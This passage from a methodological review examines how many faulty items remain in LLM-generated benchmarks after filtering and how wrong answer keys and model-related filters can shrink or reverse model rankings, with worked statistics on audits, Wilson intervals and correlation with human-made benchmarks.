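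Whether to delete or review disputed items depends on the purpose of the benchmark. Deletion works well for a broad test of ordinary ability when new items are easy to generate. In a benchmark meant to challenge the strongest models, the disputed items are the most valuable part, so reviewing them is worth the effort. If there is too little time to review them all, reviewers can start with the items where many models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. When the models' answers are scattered, as in the question about stirring the rice, someone has to go back to the source and count.

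## How many errors remain and whether they change rankings

Some faulty items remain in the benchmark after filtering and review. The most direct way to estimate how many is to have people check a sample by hand. That count does not show whether the errors distort comparisons between models, which is what most readers use a benchmark for. A wrong answer key can lower every model's score equally and leave their order unchanged, or it can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

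### What people found after filtering

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, used language models to build 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. DeepSeek-V3 turned real code into a working solution and wrote test inputs. The team ran the solution on those inputs and recorded the outputs, creating the tests that serve as the answer key. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a problem to fit the solution and tests, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected problems whose tests did not match the description.

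Six annotators then checked problems in six of the languages and accepted 87.6% of them. Acceptance rates ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description. For example, a test may call a function by a name that the problem never mentions, so a correct program fails.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming tasks as training data. They ran several solutions on each test input and used the most common output as the label. People checked 150 random tasks and found wrong labels in 19 (12.7%). In about 18 of the 19, the task asked for a function without specifying how a program should read its input and print its output, and the recorded output was empty. After the audit, Wu and colleagues added a simple rule to find empty outputs. If this rule removed those 18 tasks and no others, one task with wrong labels would remain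 among 132.

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write open-ended questions about videos, with answers and timestamped evidence. Two model judges from different companies each scored the question, the answer and the evidence out of 10, and accepted an item if the total was at least 25, so an item could pass with 5 out of 10 for the correctness of its answer. People settled disagreements between the judges. In a later audit of 1,000 items, people left 932 unchanged, corrected 24 and removed 44.

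Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-chat to write questions about satellite and aerial images for *VLRS-Bench*. Automatic checks reduced more than 6,500 candidates to 2,694. Nine experts read all of these and removed another 694.

The table compares these checks with two from earlier sections.

| Items | Automatic filtering before the check | Number checked | What counted as faulty | Result |
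|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench (Chou and colleagues) | Removal of easy problems, review by DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported | Tests that are wrong or do not fit the problem | 12.4% faulty |
| X-Coder training tasks (Wu and colleagues) | Majority votes on test outputs | 150 | Wrong voted outputs | 12.7% faulty |
| EG-VQA (Huang and colleagues) | Two judges, with people settling disagreements | 1,000 | Unanswerable question, wrong answer or unsuitable evidence | 4.4% removed, 2.4% corrected |
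| VLRS-Bench (Luo and colleagues) | Quality checks and a panel of models | All 2,694 | Problems with relevance, logic, visual support or the key | 25.8% removed |
| BenchMaker (Yuan and colleagues) | Self-checks and repeated answers | 80 | Wrong key or no correct option | 7.5% faulty |
| GameplayQA | Text-only trials | 120 | Any fault that the checkers flagged | 8% faulty |

### Why the rates are not comparable

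These figures do not show that EG-VQA's pipeline is better than AutoCodeBench's, because the checks measured different things. The AutoCodeBench annotators assumed that every problem description was correct and judged only whether the tests were sound and matched the description. They also accepted tests that missed some boundary cases, although such tests can let a wrong program pass. They saw DeepSeek-R1's verdict and reasoning beside each problem, which may have influenced their own verdicts.

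The VLRS-Bench figure describes the items before expert review, not the 2,000 that remained. Some of the removed items may also have been sound. The final benchmark has exactly 125 or 250 questions per task type and nearly equal numbers in each answer format, so the team may have dropped some questions to balance the set.

The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per test or per problem. Wu and colleagues tested their method on 500 existing programming problems with known test outputs. With eight candidate solutions per problem, the solutions the method selected passed 92.15% of the individual tests, but only 85% of them passed every test for their problem.

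That trial also shows why an audit has to use the generated items themselves. On the existing problems, the voted outputs were wrong for about 5% of tests. The trial did not reveal the empty outputs that later caused most of the wrong labels, presumably because established programming problems usually specify their input and output.

An audit fixes only the items that people read. The audit of EG-VQA left out about 10,900 of its 11,838 items. If those items have the same faults at the same rates as the audited ones, about 480 should be removed and another 260 need small corrections. These estimates are rough because the team balanced its sample across video sources, video lengths and question types, and the full set may have a different mix.

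### How much a small sample can tell

Even a perfectly conducted audit depends on which items happen to be in the sample. If people find a share p of faulty items among n random ones, a common estimate of the plausible range is the 95% Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Audit | Faulty items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | 6 of 80 | 3.5–15.4% |
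| GameplayQA | about 10 of 120 | 4.6–14.7% |
| X-Coder, voted outputs | 19 of 150 | 8.3–18.9% |
| EG-VQA, removed items | 44 of 1,000 | 3.3–5.9% |

BenchMaker's true error rate could be lower than EG-VQA's or higher than X-Coder's. People would need to read about 550 items from each of two benchmarks to have an 80% chance of telling one with 4% faulty items from one with 8%.

If a sample of n items contains no faults, the benchmark's true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, annotators found no false labels among 150 claims in CLAIMDB, so up to about 2% of its labels could still be false.

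One wrong label among the 132 remaining X-Coder tasks is compatible with an error rate from 0.1% to 4%. A new sample would give a more reliable estimate, because the team designed its rule after seeing the errors in this sample.

The intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes, and they are calculated as if faults occurred independently. But EG-VQA has nearly six items per video, and one wrong timestamp or description can cause faults in several of them. A sample that includes items from the same video therefore contains less information than the same number of independent items.

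### Measuring what a filter gained

An audit of the finished benchmark does not show how much the filters helped, because few faulty items may have been there to begin with. To measure the gain, people also need to read items that the filter removed. Let s be the share of generated items that the filter keeps, f the share of faulty items among those it keeps, and h the share among those it removes. Then

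share of faulty items before filtering: e = sf + (1 − s)h

share of faulty items that pass: b = sf / e

share of sound items lost: (1 − s)(1 − h) / (1 − e)

The next table shows three filters that each keep 80% of the items and leave a benchmark with 5% faulty ones.

| Faulty among removed items (h) | Faulty before filtering (e) | Faulty items that pass (b) | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
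| 25% | 9% | 44% | 16% |
| 60% | 16% | 25% | 10% |

Suppose a filter removes 20% of a benchmark's items, and 5% of the items it keeps are faulty. If 5% of the removed items are also faulty, the filter has made the benchmark smaller but no cleaner. If 60% of them are faulty, it has caught three quarters of the faults. An audit of only the kept items would give the same result in both cases.

If the share of items kept is known, any two of the three error rates (before filtering, among kept items and among removed items) determine the third. Auditing all three groups is still useful because inconsistent figures can expose a sampling mistake or a change in the reviewers' standards. Reviewers should see the items in random order, without knowing what the filter decided. If they read equal numbers of kept and removed items, any estimate for the whole set must weight the two groups by their actual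 sizes.

Few studies come close to this design. *DKL* compares experts' verdicts with the judge's, which gives all the quantities above, but from only 100 items. Theologitis and colleagues made a similar comparison with 150 claims. Cho and Lee had researchers read both passed and rejected items but no unfiltered sample, so their estimate of b is uncertain.

The audits of AutoCodeBench and EG-VQA covered only items that had passed quality control. For VLRS-Bench, automatic checks removed more than 3,800 candidates, and Luo and colleagues do not report how many of those were sound. Yuan and colleagues compared versions of BenchMaker with and without each check, but a model judged them, and people read only items from the finished version.

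An audit of removed items would be especially informative for X-Coder. Wu and colleagues dropped about 37% of their tasks because GPT-5 failed every one of a task's tests, whose expected outputs had been chosen by vote. They suspect that these tasks were ambiguous or incomplete. But GPT-5 would also fail a clear task if the voted outputs were wrong, and correcting the outputs would have saved that task.

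### When wrong keys leave the ranking unchanged

Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark can rank models correctly despite its faulty items. Let K be the share of faulty items in the finished benchmark, and let x and y be the accuracies of models A and B on the sound items. Suppose both models match the key on the same share p of the faulty items. Their observed scores, X and Y, are then

X = (1 − K)x + Kp

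Y = (1 − K)y + Kp

Solving for x gives a correction for model A's score, and the same correction applies to B:

x = (X − Kp) / (1 − K)

Subtracting the two equations removes p:

x − y = (X − Y) / (1 − K)

The faulty items therefore narrow the gap between the models but do not reverse it. For example, if 10% of the items are faulty and the observed scores are 74% and 69.5%, the observed gap is 4.5 points, but the gap on sound items is 5.

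To test whether a lead could be due to chance, Yuan and colleagues divide it by its standard error. For a benchmark with N items, this gives

z = (X − Y)√N / √(X(1 − X) + Y(1 − Y))

Correcting for the faulty items would divide both the lead and its standard error by 1 − K, so K cancels in their ratio. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a certain amount of unbiased noise does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking.

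The cancellation is correct for a given pair of observed scores, but faulty items have already reduced the lead between those scores. This makes a true difference harder to detect, even when the errors favor neither model. On 500 sound items, scores of 80% and 75% give z = 1.90. If 10% of the items are faulty and both models match the key on 20% of those, the scores fall to 74% and 69.5%, and z falls to 1.58. The benchmark would need about 720 items instead of 500 to bring z back to 1.90.

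The last step of the published derivation appears to contain a mistake. It gives the probability that A is really better as 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With z = 1.90, this gives the leading model only a 3% chance of being better, and a larger lead would lower that chance further. The formula should presumably be Φ(z), which gives 97%. The printed expression is the p-value of a one-sided test, the chance of seeing at least this large a lead if the two models were equally good. Interpreting Φ(z) as the probability that A is better also assumes there was no earlier reason to favour either model.

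The formula also assumes that the two scores come from independent samples, although both models answer the same items. Suppose A alone answers 45 of the 500 items correctly, B alone answers 20, and both or neither answer the rest correctly. A still leads by 5 points. A test on only the 65 items where they differ gives z = (45 − 20)/√65 = 3.1, much stronger evidence than 1.90. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a ranking look less certain than it is.

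### When wrong keys reverse the ranking

The argument depends on both models matching faulty keys equally often. This is plausible for some faults, such as a programming test that requires a function name the problem never gives. Nearly every model will fail that test, so scores will be too low, but the ranking should stay the same.

Such faults can still make the models seem more limited than they are. In the six audited languages, at least one tested model solved 66.9% of AutoCodeBench's problems. If no model can solve the 12.4% that are invalid, more than a third of the unsolved problems are invalid rather than hard. In Java, the share would be nearly 60%. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.6% in these languages, which would be about 51% of the valid problems.

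Wrong keys that come from a misconception are different, because some models share the generator's mistake and others do not. If A and B match the faulty keys at rates p₁ and p₂, the observed lead is

X − Y = (1 − K)(x − y) + K(p₁ − p₂)

Suppose 6% of the keys are wrong. Model A is right on 90% of the sound items and matches 10% of the wrong keys. Model B is right on only 88% of the sound items but matches 80% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it is closely related to the generator. Their scores are

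A: 0.94 × 90% + 0.06 × 10% = 85.2%

B: 0.94 × 88% + 0.06 × 80% = 87.5%

The weaker model, B, scores 2.3 points higher, and a larger benchmark would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. With 500 items, the corrected formula, Φ(z), gives B an 86% chance of being the better model. With 5,000 items and the same share of wrong answer keys, it gives B a chance of more than 99.9%.

The ranking reverses when the share of faulty items, K, exceeds d/(d + m), where d is the better model's lead on sound items and m is the weaker model's lead on faulty ones. The table lists this threshold for several combinations of d and m.

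| Lead on sound items (d) | Other model matches 10 points more wrong keys | 30 points more | 70 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2 points | 16.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 points | 33.3% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 points | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Several of the error rates people found after filtering are high enough to reverse a lead of one or two points if the models differ strongly on the faulty items, but a lead of 10 points is much safer.

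In the worst case, one model matches all of the faulty keys and another matches none, so faulty items can add at most their share of the benchmark to a lead. Any lead larger than that share therefore reflects a real lead on the sound items, apart from chance. On the full AutoCodeBench, the six best models in reasoning mode scored between 50.0% and 52.4%. If about 12% of the problems are faulty, as in the six audited languages, this bound cannot confirm any part of their order. The order may still be right, but confirming it would require knowing how each model did on the faulty problems.

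Benchmark makers can look for such differences by scoring the models separately on the faulty items found in an audit. Six faulty items are too few for this, and even EG-VQA's 44 would give only a rough answer. They can also compare the models using only the items that the audit found sound, though this makes the test much smaller.

Errors in marking can affect rankings in the same way. EG-VQA has open-ended answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro marks as fully correct, partly correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues compared its marks with a person's on 200 answers. Gemini gave full marks to 7 of the 54 answers that the person considered partly correct and agreed on all the others. This leniency would do little harm to the ranking if it applied equally to every model, but all 200 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the check cannot show whether it does.

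### How a filter can favour a model

An agreement filter can reduce the number of wrong keys while increasing the advantage they give to one model. Suppose 5% of the generated keys are wrong, and model B matches 60% of them while an unrelated model, A, matches 10%. These errors raise B's score by 2.5 points relative to A's.

Suppose a solver closely related to B now filters the items. If it also matches 60% of the wrong keys, the share of items with wrong keys falls to 3.4%, as in the earlier example of shared errors. But the remaining wrong keys are the ones this solver matched, so B may match 95% of them, while A still matches 10%. B's advantage from wrong keys rises to 2.9 points. The filter also removes sound items that the solver fails, and B would probably have failed many of these too, which widens the gap further.

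The effect depends on which model does the filtering. If a model related to A had filtered the items instead, it would have removed most of the wrong keys that only B matches. A solver unrelated to any tested model would be fairer, but one is hard to find when a benchmark tests models from every major company.

Chou and colleagues looked for this kind of favouritism in AutoCodeBench. They used only DeepSeek models in the pipeline, to confine any bias to one family. They then tracked five models' scores on a sample of 3,600 problems as it went through the two filters. The first removed problems that a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the tests. Ranks are in brackets.

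| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% (1) | 31.6% (1) | 38.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% (2) | 28.7% (2) | 36.2% (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% (3) | 25.7% (4) | 31.6% (4) |
| o3 | 46.4% (4) | 28.1% (3) | 34.9% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% (5) | 17.1% (5) | 22.0% (5) |

Removing the easy problems moved o3 ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Based on the scores, this filter removed at least 29% of the problems. If it removed exactly that share, DeepSeek-V3 had solved nearly all of the removed problems and o3 about 91%. DeepSeek-V3's original lead therefore came from easy problems, and o3 was better at the rest. Both rankings can be accurate for their own mix of problems, so a difficulty filter can change a ranking even if every answer key is right.

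DeepSeek-V3 may also have fallen relative to other models because the filter used a model from its own family, which is likely to solve some of the same problems. Chou and colleagues chose that model to offset any advantage DeepSeek models gained elsewhere in the pipeline.

DeepSeek-R1's own score rose by 7.5 points after its review, more than any other model's, and Chou and colleagues think the review may have favoured it slightly. The size of the rise is weak evidence of favouritism, because removing only problems that nobody can solve multiplies every score by the same factor, so the best models gain the most points. In relative terms, the scores rose by between 22% and 29%. DeepSeek-R1's rose by 26%, and Qwen's rose the most. These increases are close to what would happen if the review had removed about a fifth of the problems and no model had been able to solve them.

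Chou and colleagues conclude that their process may favour DeepSeek models, but only minimally. Their experiment can support this only for the filters. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems used for every column of the table, so any advantage DeepSeek models get from its style or choice of subject was already present before filtering. Measuring that advantage would require problems written by other models or by people, with the same models tested on each set.

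VLRS-Bench offers a little evidence on whether a model has an advantage on questions it wrote. GPT-5-chat wrote the benchmark's questions but came fourth among the general-purpose models, with an average score of 36.1%, behind GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B. It might still have had an advantage, since it could have scored lower on similar questions by another author.

### Agreement with a human-made benchmark

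A more direct test of a generated benchmark is whether it ranks models the same way a trusted benchmark does. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on BenchMaker's questions and on human-made benchmarks on the same subjects. They measured the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line. It was 0.967 for MMLU-Pro, 0.958 for HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and 0.935 for MATH.

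Even with correlations this high, rankings can change. If the 12 models' MMLU-Pro scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.967 would mean that the scores typically differed by about 2.5 points from what the generated benchmark predicted. Models with scores closer together than that could easily swap places. The correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only 12 models. If they were a random sample, the plausible range would be about 0.88 to 0.99.

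Yuan and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of 0.966 over the three subjects. For 12 models without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (12 × (12² − 1))

Each swap between two neighbouring models lowers the rank correlation by 0.007, so an average correlation of 0.966 is equivalent to about five such swaps per subject. A correlation this high is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to decide which of two similar models is better.

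Removing faulty items only partly explains the high correlations. On the mathematics questions, a simple prompt gave a correlation of 0.687 with MATH. Varying the questions raised it to 0.778, and checking for wrong answers then raised it to 0.838. Generating harder questions raised it to 0.935, even though the judge's faithfulness score fell. Variety and difficulty thus added more to the correlation than the checks did, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the components.

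Benchmarks that BenchMaker generated from two wordings of the same request agreed even more closely, with correlations of 0.982 to 0.986. This shows that its results are stable across wordings, but the answer keys could still be wrong, because the same generator can repeat a misconception in both benchmarks.

A high correlation can also hide an advantage for a single model. Suppose a generated benchmark reproduces the scores of 12 models perfectly, except that it gives one average model five extra points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is still 0.99, even though that model could overtake several others. To find such an advantage, benchmark makers have to compare each model's scores on the two benchmarks, starting with the generator, the solvers and models closely related to them.
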